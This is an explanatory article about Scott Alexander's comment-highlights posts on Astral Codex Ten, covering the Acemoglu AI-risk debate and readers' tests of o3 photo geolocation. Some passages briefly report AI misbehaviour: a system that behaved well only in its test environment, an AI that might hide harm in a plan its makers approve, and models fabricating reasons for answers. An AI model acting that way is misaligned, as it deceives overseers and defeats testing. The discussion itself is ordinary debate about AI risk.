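# Highlights From The Comments: Scott Alexander's Replies to His Readers on Astral Codex Ten

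## What are the "Highlights From The Comments" posts, and how many concern AI?

"Highlights From The Comments" is a recurring kind of post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. Days or weeks after publishing an essay, Alexander quotes a selection of readers' comments on it and answers them. Each title names the post's subject, as in "Highlights From The Comments On Polyamory". The original essay may be a book review, a survey of medical studies, a voting guide or a quarrel with another writer.

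Few of these posts are about AI. One from 2021 covers the economist Daron Acemoglu and the risks of AI, and one from 2025 covers readers' tests of how well o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, can tell where a photo was taken. Far more of the series is about medicine, politics and social questions.

### The blogs and their commenters

Alexander became known for an earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. "Scott Alexander" is his real first and middle name, and he tried to keep his surname private. In June 2020 he deleted the blog after a New York Times reporter told him that a planned article would reveal his surname. The MetaFilter user Sokka shot first quoted his statement at the time in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex*. According to Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, Alexander felt that the disclosure would jeopardise his job for reasons of professional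 ethics. The old archive later came back online, and in 2021 he started Astral Codex Ten on Substack. By then he had written more than 1,500 posts, according to a beginner's guide to them by Crawford (2021).

Many of his readers regard the comment section as a reason to visit. The fullest description of it is Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), a reader's anonymous finalist in the blog's annual review contest. The reader wrote a program to collect the comments on both of Alexander's blogs since 2013. It gathered about 1.8 million comments on 2,460 posts, from 24,485 people other than Alexander. About 40% of those people had commented only once. A commenter called Deiseach had written 20,685 comments, more than 1% of the total, and Alexander had written 11,249.

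Comments per post rose steeply in 2014 and 2015, peaked in April 2016, and then settled at roughly 400 to 600 for three years. After the move to Substack in 2021, they started lower, at perhaps 300 to 400, but had returned to at least the old level by 2024.

The reviewer devised their own measures, called some of the code "janky", and had ChatGPT write part of it. The program could not read threads reserved for paying subscribers, and it lost a few comments on very long pages. A search for politically sensitive words beginning with "trans" also picked up "transport" and "transparent". The reviewer estimated complexity of thought from the length of comments and words, which is a loose stand-in at best, so the plain counts are more trustworthy than the scores for quality.

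Readers also disputed what happened in 2016. Under the review on Astral Codex Ten, one of them pointed out that the break came a month before Alexander began running more frequent open threads, where readers discuss whatever they like. More of these threads could spread the same conversation over more pages. The reviewer replied that the pattern remains, with more noise, when the open threads are left out. That rules out a simple counting error but doesn't show why people commented less, and the reviewer admitted to having no decisive test. The drop in 2021 has more obvious possible causes. Alexander had been away for most of a year, and commenters complained that Substack's pages loaded slowly and lost their place on a phone.

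The size of the comment threads helps explain why a highlights post is useful. A typical comment runs to about 110 words, so a thread of 400 comments comes to about 44,000 words, the length of a short novel. The reviewer quotes a commenter, benwave, who had given up trying to take part because the section had grown too big for anyone to get noticed. The share of comments that receive no reply has risen slowly since 2016.

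### From thread to post

Not every essay gets a highlights post, partly because Alexander is short of time. *Highlights From The Comments*, an entry in an online archive of the blog, collects several of his notices about the series. In one, he thanked readers for good comments on the previous week's "controversial posts" and said he hoped to make one or two highlights posts from them. In December 2025, he hoped to do the same "eventually" for his essay on the "vibecession", the gap between gloomy public opinion and better economic statistics, but said he was swamped.

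When Alexander does write a highlights post, it tends to follow the original post within weeks. Play Podcasts' *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*, a directory page for audio readings of the blog, dates the episode on his kidney donation to 28 October 2023 and the highlights episode to 16 November. The episodes for his 2026 essay on the cartoonist Scott Adams and its highlights post were six days apart.

Alexander picks comments for various reasons. He opened the post on Columbus Day with what he called the most popular comments, which objected to a paragraph about new holidays replacing old ones. In the post on unpredictable reward, a topic in neuroscience, he wrote that he mostly wanted to show readers one particular comment. He published the post on his California ballot on a Saturday, outside his usual schedule, so readers would see it before they filled in their ballots.

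He then sorts the comments he has picked, and many of the posts open with a table of contents. Sometimes he sorts by who is speaking. The post on missing heritability (the gap between how heritable traits look in twin studies and how much of that heritability DNA studies can account for) has groups for people named in the essay, experts, corrections and other comments. The kidney post has separate sections for donors and recipients. The vibecession post is instead sorted by the questions in dispute. Sorting by question makes it easier to see where an argument stands, while sorting by speaker lets readers see whose knowledge lies behind a comment, which matters more on a technical subject.

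Alexander organizes other posts by objection. In December 2022 he argued that news media often mislead but very rarely invent facts. Many readers disagreed, and he defended the claim first in a separate essay and then in a highlights post, whose contents appear in Play Podcasts' *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*. One section holds comments accusing him of defining "lie" too strictly, another addresses comments that equate lying with very sloppy reasoning, and a later one collects clear examples of media lies. The last section is "My Actual Thoughts". He sorted the polyamory post partly by the strength of his own reply, putting comments he could answer with something like statistics ahead of "Comments I Will Argue Against Despite Not Having Statistics, Sorry".

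Within each section, Alexander names the commenter, links to the comment, quotes it and responds below. The person quoted need not have written in the thread. For example, the first item in a July 2022 post concerns an article by another blogger, Zvi (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Alexander had predicted in the original post that someone would argue the opposite of his thesis about how organisations handle criticism. Zvi then wrote something close to that, and Alexander quoted Zvi's reply to him.

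Highlights posts can be longer than the essays they follow. The reading of "Does Capitalism Beat Charity?" lasts 13 minutes, and the reading of its highlights post lasts 30. The kidney essay runs 38 minutes and its highlights post 55. The Scott Adams essay is longer than its highlights post, at 70 minutes compared with 50.

Several posts end with a section on what has changed. The one on capitalism and charity closes with "Updates And Conclusions", and the Scott Adams post ends with "Summary/Updates", according to the contents list in Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). Alexander's readers use "update" to mean changing how probable they think a claim is in response to new evidence or arguments.

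Alexander also answers readers outside the Highlights posts. He names a "comment of the week" in some open threads, and a single comment can prompt a whole essay. In 2026 he wrote "Slightly Against The 'Other People's Money' Argument Against Aid" in response to a reader called Fabian, who had asked why supporters of foreign aid want to make their fellow citizens pay for it.

### How many posts, and on what

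Astral Codex Ten publishes a *Sitemap* of its posts for each year. The 2021 *Sitemap* lists 17 highlights posts, beginning with one on Fredrik deBoer's book *The Cult Of Smart*. The 2024 edition lists nine, and the 2026 edition lists two up to mid-April. One of these 28 titles mentions AI. The table adds posts from the years between, and some of its counts are minimums.

| Period | Highlights posts | On AI |
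|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 1 (Acemoglu) |
| 2022 | at least 11 | none among these |
| 2023 | at least 3 | none among these |
| 2024 | 9 | 0 |
| 2025 | at least 2 | at least 1 (o3 and photographs) |
| 2026, to mid-April | 2 | 0 |

Play Podcasts lists no further highlights episode up to 20 May 2026. Alexander wrote highlights posts most often in his early years on Substack. He published ten between September and December 2022, on subjects including weight-loss drugs, brain waves, billionaires and California's Central Valley.

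About a third of the 2021 posts were about medicine and mental health, including ivermectin, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and apps for treating insomnia. Two more were about education, one on *The Cult Of Smart* and the other on children who miss school. The rest ranged from Viktor Orban to modern architecture. The 2024 posts were mostly about social and political subjects, including prisons, homelessness and the debate over whether COVID came from a laboratory, though they also covered Nietzsche.

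A count by title could miss posts that discuss AI under another heading. The named sections of the 2023 post on Elon Musk, where AI would be a natural topic, cover his intelligence, his mental health, Tesla, the Boring Company, Twitter and Mars, but not AI.

Few highlights posts concern AI, although Alexander often writes about it. The 2024 index contains at least ten posts on the subject, including "AI Sleeper Agents", "The Road To Honest AI" and "Claude Fights Back", and none of them led to a highlights post. Neither did his essays from early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It is unclear why he so rarely uses the format for AI. He wrote a second essay on Moltbook within days of the first, and such follow-ups may replace highlights posts.

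### What the format offers and where it can mislead

Alexander made his case for answering commenters in passing, in one of his collections of links. The item, which the archive entry *Highlights From The Comments* reproduces, concerns a debate about God, the apparent fine-tuning of the universe and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He recommended an essay by the blogger Dylan Black and praised Black's own highlights thread even more. Anyone can write up the standard argument for a position, he wrote, but "the real benefit comes when you see someone's back-and-forth with smart critics". He also gave Black credit for answering so many people.

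An essayist choosing which objections to answer tends to pick those he has already thought of. Critics raise others, and his replies show whether his argument holds up against them. The posts let readers who skip the comment thread see some of this exchange, and they give commenters a reason to write carefully.

The weakness of the format is that Alexander chooses which comments to quote, writes the headings above them and replies last. An author in that position could skip the most damaging objection and answer weak ones, and the post would look just as open-minded. The selection may also create the opposite bias, making a thread look more intelligent than it was, because thoughtful comments make better reading than angry or confused ones.

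Some features of the format work against this. The original thread stays public, and the links let readers check quotations in context. Alexander also includes direct opposition, as in the post on capitalism and charity, which has a section called "Comments Directly Arguing Against My Main Point, Thank You". But to check whether he left out a better objection, readers have to read the thread, which a highlights post otherwise saves them from doing.

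Readers usually can't tell how common a quoted view was. Five critical comments might be the only five or a sample of two hundred. Alexander sometimes gives a tally, as he did in 2022 after one camp of commenters accused the other of lying in response to an essay on jhana, a state of bliss that some meditators report. Even a full count would describe an unusual group. Alexander has called his readers "a heavily-selected population" when presenting his surveys of them, and commenters are a self-selected subset of those readers. An objection can be sound even if few commenters agree with it, so a highlights post is a much better source of arguments than of evidence about how many people accept them.

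The "back-and-forth" is also short, usually just the essay, a comment and Alexander's answer. A commenter who is unsatisfied with the answer can reply under the new post, but that reply is one of hundreds of comments, and Alexander seldom writes a second round of highlights.

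## What did readers object to in Alexander's defence of worrying about AI risk?

In 2021 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a Washington Post article about AI that MIT News summarises as a call for oversight. He thought AI was already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic politics, and that society could steer it either towards displacing and monitoring people or towards helping them do their work. He contrasted these present harms with long-term AI risk, the danger from future systems more capable than people. He wrote that almost all progress so far had come on narrow tasks and had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He thought existing AI was nowhere near true reasoning, and that people should attend to the harm it was already doing and "stop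 worrying about evil super-intelligence".

Alexander replied in late July in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He mainly criticized Acemoglu for reasoning that because AI is dangerous now, it won't be dangerous later. He wrote that nobody would argue that because climate change already contributes to wildfires, we can forget about famine in 2100. He also thought the quarrel was needless, since researchers on current and future AI risks had agreed on shared goals at a conference at Asilomar, and some of their work helps with both. For example, methods for seeing how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later expose an AI that conceals its real goals.

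Alexander then questioned the present harms. Acemoglu had called the effect on employment the "most ominous" one, and cited his own research as showing that firms which increase their AI adoption by 1% cut hiring by about 1%. But in the research paper, Acemoglu reported no discernible effect on jobs or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander expected AI to cause unemployment eventually, but he thought this was weak evidence for someone who wanted visible harms to take priority over speculative ones. On surveillance, he argued that any general-purpose technology makes evildoing more efficient, as electricity does for police states, whereas superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class of actor", with ethics that people only partly control.

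A reader pointed out that Acemoglu did give a reason to discount the long-term danger of AI when he wrote, if only in a couple of sentences, that current progress has little to do with AGI. Alexander was right that present danger is no evidence against future danger, but he went too far in writing that Acemoglu's article contained no argument besides the present danger.

### Is there only so much worry to go round?

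Other readers offered a stronger version of Acemoglu's argument than the one he gave. They said the public has limited interest in AI, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for unemployment or autonomous weapons. They argued that if Acemoglu believes the near-term risks are bigger, he can fairly ask people to shift their attention without first disproving the long-term ones.

Alexander answered the next day in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He agreed that this could make sense but asked why nobody argues that way about other subjects. No one says we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality. The two concerns support each other, since both make people warier of police abuse. Nor does anyone tell the public to stop worrying about obstruction in Congress and think about COVID variants in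 poor countries, because the subjects are too unrelated to compete for attention.

That left pairs that might be close enough to compete without being allies. Alexander tried pairing nuclear war with the civil war in Ethiopia, and pandemic preparedness with people dying of pneumonia today. Both pairs set a large speculative danger against a smaller present one, as in the AI case, and he thought both still sounded odd. In economic terms, he explained, two concerns can be complements, where more of one raises demand for the other, or substitutes, where more of one lowers it. He wrote sarcastically that rescuing Acemoglu's argument would require believing that near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two substitutes in the whole intellectual world.

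Alexander's parallels prove less than he wanted. He judged each by whether anyone would say it aloud, which depends on manners as well as on whether the causes compete. He came close to admitting this later in the essay, when he suggested that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other's causes. If they do, their silence is no evidence that pandemic preparedness and pneumonia don't compete. A health ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between stockpiles for a future epidemic and beds for this winter's patients.

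Many of the officials and journalists who deal with one AI risk also deal with the other. A parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI may have to choose between discussing job losses and superintelligence. But perhaps the committee would never have met without the alarm about superintelligence, which would then have helped draw attention to job losses. Either result is possible under Alexander's model, and he said it was hard to tell which applies. Finding out would require measuring how coverage of one risk affects coverage of the other, and neither he nor his critics had such evidence.

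Alexander's argument about money was stronger. He remembered one real argument of this type, an article urging funders to support disabled people instead of researching cures. It made sense because a single agency or charity might pay for both. Donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk funded work on long-term AI risk. He thought that if they gave it up, the fund would turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk to some other project. That is a good reason to doubt that Acemoglu could redirect those donations, but it doesn't cover government budgets or public attention, which the steelman was about.

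### Can today's AI lead to superintelligence?

In early August, Alexander collected further objections in the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He joked in the subtitle that by "highlights" he meant "arguments".

Eugene Norman objected to the analogy with climate change. He wrote that climate change now and climate change later are the same process, but there is no certainty that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. He was sure it wouldn't, because the algorithms have no way of becoming self-aware. Alexander replied that computers without self-awareness already beat people at chess, Go and StarCraft, and he expected them to manage whatever else people think requires it. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander added that even if a naval engineer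 proved that no submarine truly swims, the submarine could still fire its nuclear weapons.

This deals with self-awareness but not with Norman's doubt that present AI is an early stage of the dangerous kind. Alexander addressed that doubt in his reply to the next comment, in which Chris Thomas compared algorithms to the street punks Batman beats up. Thomas wrote that algorithms do harm on someone else's behalf and lack the components of a general superintelligence.

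Alexander answered by distinguishing a learning algorithm from the strategy it learns. He made up a formula for parole decisions, c² + 2a + 99999b, where a is the offender's age, b is whether the offender is black, and c is the severity of the crime out of ten. The enormous weight on b makes the formula racist, but it will never become superintelligent, and asking it to play chess makes no sense. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, and the same learning method then mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. It couldn't learn to invent rockets, since rocketry isn't a board game it can practise alone. Alexander thought the labels "narrow" and "general" hid such intermediate cases, and he expected learning systems to handle a gradually wider range of tasks, from board games to video games, then writing and art, and eventually whole careers.

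Another reader, Souf, suspected a sleight of hand, asking why all these advances should lie on a line that ends in AGI when Alexander himself called AGI a new class of actor. Alexander replied that human brains look much like larger rat brains, so enlarging a basic learner seems to produce human intelligence. He described existing AI as a "blob of learning-ability" that engineers point at a task and supply with data. OpenAI had used the same approach to produce essays, music and pictures.

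He also said this might fail because people have better bodies for gathering experience, learn from far fewer examples, and have a system of motivation and attention that AI might lack. He thought that system was the most likely of the three to need a real breakthrough. This is the most useful answer in the post because it gives sceptics something specific to watch for. But he admitted he was confused about how modern AI works, and a reader of the highlights post on Astral Codex Ten urged him to try a basic AI project himself, saying he would learn more from hands-on work than from papers.

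### How likely is it, and how soon?

Souf had also asked for a convincing argument that AGI was possible within about 50 years, and why researchers put the chance at tens of percent rather than millionths. Alexander pointed to AI Impacts, a group that estimates how capable computers were in past decades, extends the trend, and finds when it reaches the human level, which is usually around the middle of the century. He conceded that "capable" is hard to define and that the method wouldn't satisfy a jury. In the end he relied on a starting guess of 50-50, and said that trends, expert opinion and prediction markets all raised his estimate.

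A 50-50 starting guess is weak support because it has no date attached. The odds of AGI arriving by 2050 and by 2100 can't both be even unless there is no chance of it arriving in between, and someone who doesn't know when it will arrive has no reason to prefer one year to the other. Alexander admitted how little he had to go on but kept the estimate.

DYoshida objected that people worried about AI risk talk as if AGI were 5 or 10 years off, but when someone objects, they say that even a small chance of disaster deserves study. Then they go back to talking as before. DYoshida called this a motte-and-bailey, which means retreating from a bold claim to a safe one under attack. Alexander didn't know how much of this was confusion and how much came from different people holding different opinions. He quoted the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave a 25% chance of a global catastrophe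 this century and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one happened. Together those make about a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving AI, so someone can think it probably won't happen and still be frightened.

So a person can hold both attitudes honestly, but that doesn't settle whether the people DYoshida had met did. Comments in the Astral Codex Ten thread that Alexander didn't quote address this more directly. One reader wrote that they and, as far as they knew, all their colleagues gave at least a 10% chance to "crazy AI stuff" by 2030. Someone replying in the same exchange guessed that the speakers in question really did put the chance above 50%, in which case they were making the bold claim sincerely.

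### Can anyone do something useful now?

Lizard Man argued that fixing today's AI will teach people about any long-term threat, while work on superintelligence may do nothing for today's problems. Alexander mostly agreed, having already said that the two kinds of work help each other, but he wouldn't drop the long-term work. He thought the best reason for dropping it was that people can't fix a problem until they have examples to experiment on, but he answered that researchers can produce small examples early. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps a list of AI systems that met their stated goals in unintended ways. One of them learned to recognise its testing environment, behaved well there, and misbehaved again outside it. Alexander would rather study that in a lab now than meet it in a weapons system in twenty years.

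Alexander compared dangers that don't yet appear even in labs to the Y2K bug. Programmers in 1970 could have predicted that storing only two digits of the year would cause trouble, even though they couldn't have known what computers would be like in 2000.

Dionysus doubted that early work on AI risk could help at all. In the commenter's story, a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 sees gunpowder weapons improving, foresees explosions that destroy whole cities, and proposes a Gunpowder Safety Committee. The engineer is right about the explosions, but the committee is useless because centuries will pass before anyone discovers uranium. A more practical colleague worries about Ottoman cannons. Another comment made a similar point about a Stone Age man who sees a vision of the Burj Dubai and thinks he can build it by piling up more rocks. Deiseach, the blog's most prolific commenter,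 wanted present problems dealt with first, and compared AI risk to a fifty-foot dog that could wait until someone had dealt with the ordinary dog biting Deiseach's backside.

Alexander replied that such metaphors assume their conclusions. Worrying about AI looks foolish if we compare it to cases where people would have been wrong to worry, and it is just as easy to choose cases where they would have been right. Long-term AI risk might correspond to either the nuclear weapons in the story or the Ottoman cannons. He finished with a parody in which a caveman fights a three-headed dog in Constantinople.

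Alexander was right about the metaphors, but besides telling a story, Dionysus argued that people can foresee a danger correctly and still be unable to prepare for it if they don't know how it will work. Alexander dealt with this objection less well than any other in the post. He came closest to answering it with Krakovna's example and the Y2K bug, but both involve dangers whose cause was already known.

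Alexander's plainest concession was on a side issue. He had ended the original post by telling people to resist the urge to spread misinformation for clicks. CraigMichael objected that changing the incentives, such as by paying for single articles or for answers to questions, would work better than willpower. Alexander admitted that he had used the line as a rhetorical device in a paragraph against saying false things for rhetorical effect. But he doubted that new incentives would solve the problem, because a virtuous product has to be both good for people and fun, while its rivals only have to be fun.

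### What Alexander left out

Alexander responded to some strong objections, including Norman's and Dionysus's. But he left out a long dispute in the thread about whether he had read Acemoglu too literally. One commenter took Acemoglu to mean that people shouldn't let superintelligence distract them from current harms. Another replied that Acemoglu could have written "not only" and hadn't. The second reading fits the words better, but the first deserved an answer in the post because it would have weakened Alexander's main charge. He also omitted a comparison of worry to a government budget, in which ministers can always find a little more for one programme but the total still limits spending on all of them. His essay on trade-offs partly addresses that comparison.

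Several of the missing objections concern superintelligence itself. Some readers asked how software could take over the world by intelligence alone, when people have always needed experiments to develop technology. Others asked why its makers couldn't keep it in a "box", cut off from outside systems. Commenters answered that an AI has to affect the world to be useful, and that it could hide something harmful in a plan its makers approve. Another reader thought that Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it, had badly damaged the field's credibility. Alexander replied in the thread that no serious advocate relies on it.

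The question about experiments deserved space in the post more than CraigMichael's ideas about online payments did. Alexander has since given the question some weight in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). One reason he gives there why superintelligence might be slow to transform technology is that inventors need to tinker widely with each generation of technology before they can reach the next.

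### Alexander and Acemoglu in 2026

In the same post, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He now gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no international pause. He writes that AI can already answer questions in quantum physics, but that it gets confused, lacks awareness of its situation and isn't good at acting as an agent. This last weakness resembles the one he identified in 2021. A reader on Astral Codex Ten offered to bet $1,000 against $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge-work positions by 2027. That differs from Alexander's forecast, which is about when AI will be able to do those jobs. He expects a delay after that, quite possibly of several years, before AI actually does them.

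Given the current level of safety work, Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. He "nervously but committedly" supports campaigning for a pause, even though he thinks a 30-year pause would leave time for other disasters, and he gives bioweapons, nuclear war and social decline a 5% chance each. He still dislikes arguments that set one cause against another. When others debate whether to favour a pause or safety research, he answers that the best outcomes involve both and that safety funders have enough money for each.

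Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, still has the same main concern. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024), he urged people to stop treating AI as if it were human and to ask who controls it. In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an interview on the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, he argued that technology's course is not fixed and that today's choices will decide whether AI helps workers or mainly replaces them. He told Fortune (2026) that he expects AI to add about 0.55% over the next decade to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital. He thinks companies can profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term.

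Acemoglu now speaks more highly of what AI can do. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still call AI a stochastic parrot, a machine that strings words together without understanding. He praised its work on mathematical proofs, though in 2021 he had written that AI was nowhere near true reasoning. He also said that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely moved, which fits Alexander's doubts about the original article. His great fear now is that half or more of the population could become jobless in the future and that liberal democracy would not survive it.

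In Alexander's most likely scenario, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. But he gives only a 20% chance to AI creating an underclass that lasts longer than a generation, because he thinks superintelligence would soon either make everyone rich or kill everyone.

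## What did readers' own tests show about OpenAI's o3?

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene from somewhere in the world and mark its location on a map. Closer guesses earn more points. Skilled players look at road markings, utility poles, plants and soil colour.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. About two weeks later, the journalist Kelsey Piper posted that it could work out where ordinary photographs were taken. She had given it a picture of a beach under a grey sky, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The reasons it gave, such as tan sand, medium surf and frequent winter cloud, would fit many beaches.

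Some people suspected that o3 had cheated by reading hidden location data in the image file, tracing Piper's internet address, or drawing on her earlier conversations. The last suspicion was reasonable, because the programmer Simon Willison (2025) found in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* that o3 used his previous chats unless he turned off ChatGPT's memory.

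### Alexander's test

In May 2025 Alexander tried to rule out such tricks and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He used one picture from Street View and took the rest from his own unpublished photographs. Only one picture came from within a thousand miles of where he was. He pasted screenshots of the pictures into a drawing program and saved them again to remove hidden data, then flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with Street View. He also used Piper's prompt of roughly a thousand words, which has o3 list what it can see, name five candidate regions and then try to disprove its top choice.

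The first picture showed a flat, grassy plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico. o3 identified the right region, the Llano Estacado, but when Alexander asked for a precise spot, its guess was about 110 miles off. The second showed rocks on a Himalayan trail, where he had planted the flag of an imaginary country. o3's answer, "Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep, ±8 km", was right.

It did worse on the other three. For a dorm room in California, it suggested Ohio State University, though only as a typical example, and correctly dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007. It placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. For a brown patch of the Mekong in Thailand, its first guess was the Ganges, and the Mekong was its fourth. When Alexander added that the picture was from 2008, o3 guessed the Mekong first, but chose a stretch in Cambodia, more than 1,000 km away. He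 also tried a picture of the whole Michigan house with that lawn, and o3 placed it in Minnesota.

o3's first answer was right for one picture in six and close for another. Alexander still concluded that "The AI really is great", because even the near misses came from pictures that showed so little. A reader in the Astral Codex Ten thread thought he was grading unevenly. The reader argued that naming the wrong stretch of the right river feels like a success because rivers have names, while Wisconsin, o3's third guess for the Michigan lawn, feels like a failure even though it was closer to the right location.

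Alexander cared about the result because of an argument over superintelligence. Some people expect a superintelligence to do things that now look impossible, as a helicopter would to a chimp that feels safe up a tree. Others reply that people can imagine far more than they can build, so even a much smarter AI might only build things we have thought of, such as starships. Alexander wrote that watching o3 was the first time he had felt himself "in the chimp's world, staring at the helicopter". By the end of the essay he was slightly calmer, because o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand and failed when a picture had too few of them.

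### Readers' photographs

Many readers then tried o3 on their own pictures, and Alexander collected some of their results in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. A commenter called Disordered Fermion ran the most thorough test, giving o3 ten personal photographs without their metadata, each in a separate conversation using Piper's prompt.

| True location | o3's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
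| Fort Frederick State Park, Maryland | Correct | None |
| Resort on the Gulf of Papagayo, Costa Rica | The right gulf, then the right resort after a further prompt | None |
| Jerusalem | The right city, then the Valley of the Cross after a further prompt | Within 1 km |
| Ford Piquette plant, Detroit | Packard building, Detroit | 3 km |
| Gatlinsburg, Tennessee | Atlanta, Georgia | 230 km |
| Spruce Knob, West Virginia | Mount Rogers, Virginia | 280 km |
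| College Park, Maryland | Lansing, Michigan | 760 km |
| Six Flags, New Jersey | Southern California | 3,800 km |
| Buffalo, New York | South Wales | 5,500 km |
| Central Illinois | Honshu, Japan | 10,500 km |

o3 came within about 3 km on four of the ten, two of them only after a further prompt, and within 300 km on two more. The median error was about 255 km. That is still impressive, but the original post gave a different impression. Its readers might have expected o3 to struggle with a dorm room or a patch of grass. They would hardly have expected it to put an amusement park on the wrong side of the United States, or Illinois in Japan.

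Results from Asia were worse. A reader called Vadim tried several unpublished photographs of Siberian streets. o3 recognised Russia when it saw Russian writing or a flag, but otherwise it sometimes got the country wrong. Even when it got the country right, it was usually thousands of kilometres out. Another reader, Torches Together, gave it a clear picture of mountains in Kyrgyzstan, and it guessed Colorado. On a second attempt it spent seven minutes suggesting Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in Central Asia. It located the same reader's photograph of a French town square exactly, after more than 15 minutes.

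Alexander first wondered in the thread whether o3 was good at nature and bad at buildings. He asked for a Siberian forest, but the reader didn't have one and tried a natural scene from Bashkortostan, a Russian region around the southern Urals. o3's first guess was Poland. In the highlights post, Alexander instead adopted Fermion's explanation that o3 does well at tourist destinations because people photograph them so often. Piper's beach and the Nepal trail fit this explanation, as do the failures in Michigan and Siberia.

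The rule fits Fermion's own list less well. Gatlinsburg is a resort town beside a famous national park, and Six Flags is an amusement park, yet o3 missed both. Its success probably depends both on how many pictures of a place are online and on whether the place looks different from others of its kind.

Some of o3's apparent successes may come from ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One commenter was amazed that o3 identified a sparsely populated island in the Philippines. A comment elsewhere in the Astral Codex Ten thread traced a similar success to a request for travel advice about the island months earlier.

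Readers also re-ran Alexander's own pictures, but the highlights post omits these attempts. One reader gave o3 the picture of the plain three times with Piper's prompt. Each time it chose eastern Colorado or just across the Kansas border, and the right region was never among its five candidates. Another reader ran the pictures several times, and o3 got only Nepal right. Alexander also left out the part of Torches Together's comment reporting that o3 succeeded on Nepal but failed badly on Piper's beach, the photograph that had started the excitement. o3's answers vary between attempts, so a single success shows that it can locate a picture, but not how often it will.

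### Did o3 just guess Everest?

A reader called Rappatoni thought the Nepal answer was an educated guess, because anyone planting a fantasy flag on bare rock in that part of the world is probably near Everest. Everest Base Camp is about 3.3 km north-east of Gorak Shep.

Alexander doubted this. o3 had also given coordinates, 28.00° N, 86.85° E, which he had left out of the original post. He admitted they were closer to Base Camp than to his real position, somewhere on the path from Gorak Shep to a peak called Kala Pattar. But o3 had rounded them to a hundredth of a degree, or roughly a kilometre, and he thought that margin covered Base Camp and almost reached the real spot. He put more weight on o3's written reasoning, which discussed the trail to Base Camp, not the camp itself.

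This doesn't refute Rappatoni, since a guess about where tourists take photographs could also land on the trail. One reader in the thread just chose between Nepal's two most popular treks, picked the wrong one and still came within about 300 km. The written reasoning is also weak evidence. Researchers at Georgia Tech had expert players check the reasons several AI models gave for their locations, and the experts found that some were fabricated. James Hays, one of the researchers, believes the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support the answer. If so, Alexander has less reason to be reassured that o3 relies on clues people can understand.

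He did try new pictures. From a vague photograph of a mountainside, o3 correctly guessed the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It mistook a close-up from Mount Olympus in Greece for a limestone trail in the American Midwest, and its next four guesses were also wrong. Given the full photograph, it ranked Mont Ventoux in France first and Olympus third. Alexander thought these results fit the tourist rule, since Fuji gets more visitors than Olympus. They also fit Rappatoni's view, because Fuji is an obvious guess for anyone who knows only that the picture shows a mountain.

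### Are the best human players as good?

Alex Zavoluk objected that most people don't realise how good GeoGuessr players can get, and recommended the videos of Trevor Rainbolt, who can locate a scene in seconds while talking about something else. Alexander replied that much of Rainbolt's method depends on roads and on Street View itself, including which Google car covered which region, and wondered whether the method would work on pictures without a street. But he had also seen clips of Rainbolt locating pictures that showed little more than blue sky, though he couldn't tell how many failed attempts there had been. He wrote that if the skill was real, people should expect to be even more surprised by superintelligence.

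Sam Patterson, who ranked just below the game's top division, had already played five rounds against o3, as Willison describes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Patterson was closer in three of them, but o3 won narrowly on points. He also planted false location data in some images, and o3 rejected it because it didn't match the scene. Alexander discounted the close score because Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt and about half of his pictures included signs with place names, which made them too easy to separate a good player from a great one.

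Readers on Twitter pointed Alexander to GeoBench, a test on which, by his account, AI models were about equal to human professionals. Google's Gemini ranked above o3. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench*, the test uses scenes from five maps made by GeoGuessr players. Most models were tested on only 100 images from the main map, and some of the more expensive ones on as few as 20, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. The comparison still supports Zavoluk, because it puts o3 within the range of human skill.

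### Did OpenAI train o3 to play?

Daniel Kang made the objection that impressed Alexander most. He argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many tasks like GeoGuessr, because answers are easy to check against the true location. Specialised systems with enough data have beaten people at such tasks since AlphaGo, the program that defeated a Go champion in 2016. Kang therefore thought the result "shouldn't update you very much" about AI in general. As a precedent, he said some Stanford students had "hacked together" a system that crushed a professional he called "rainman" in 2022.

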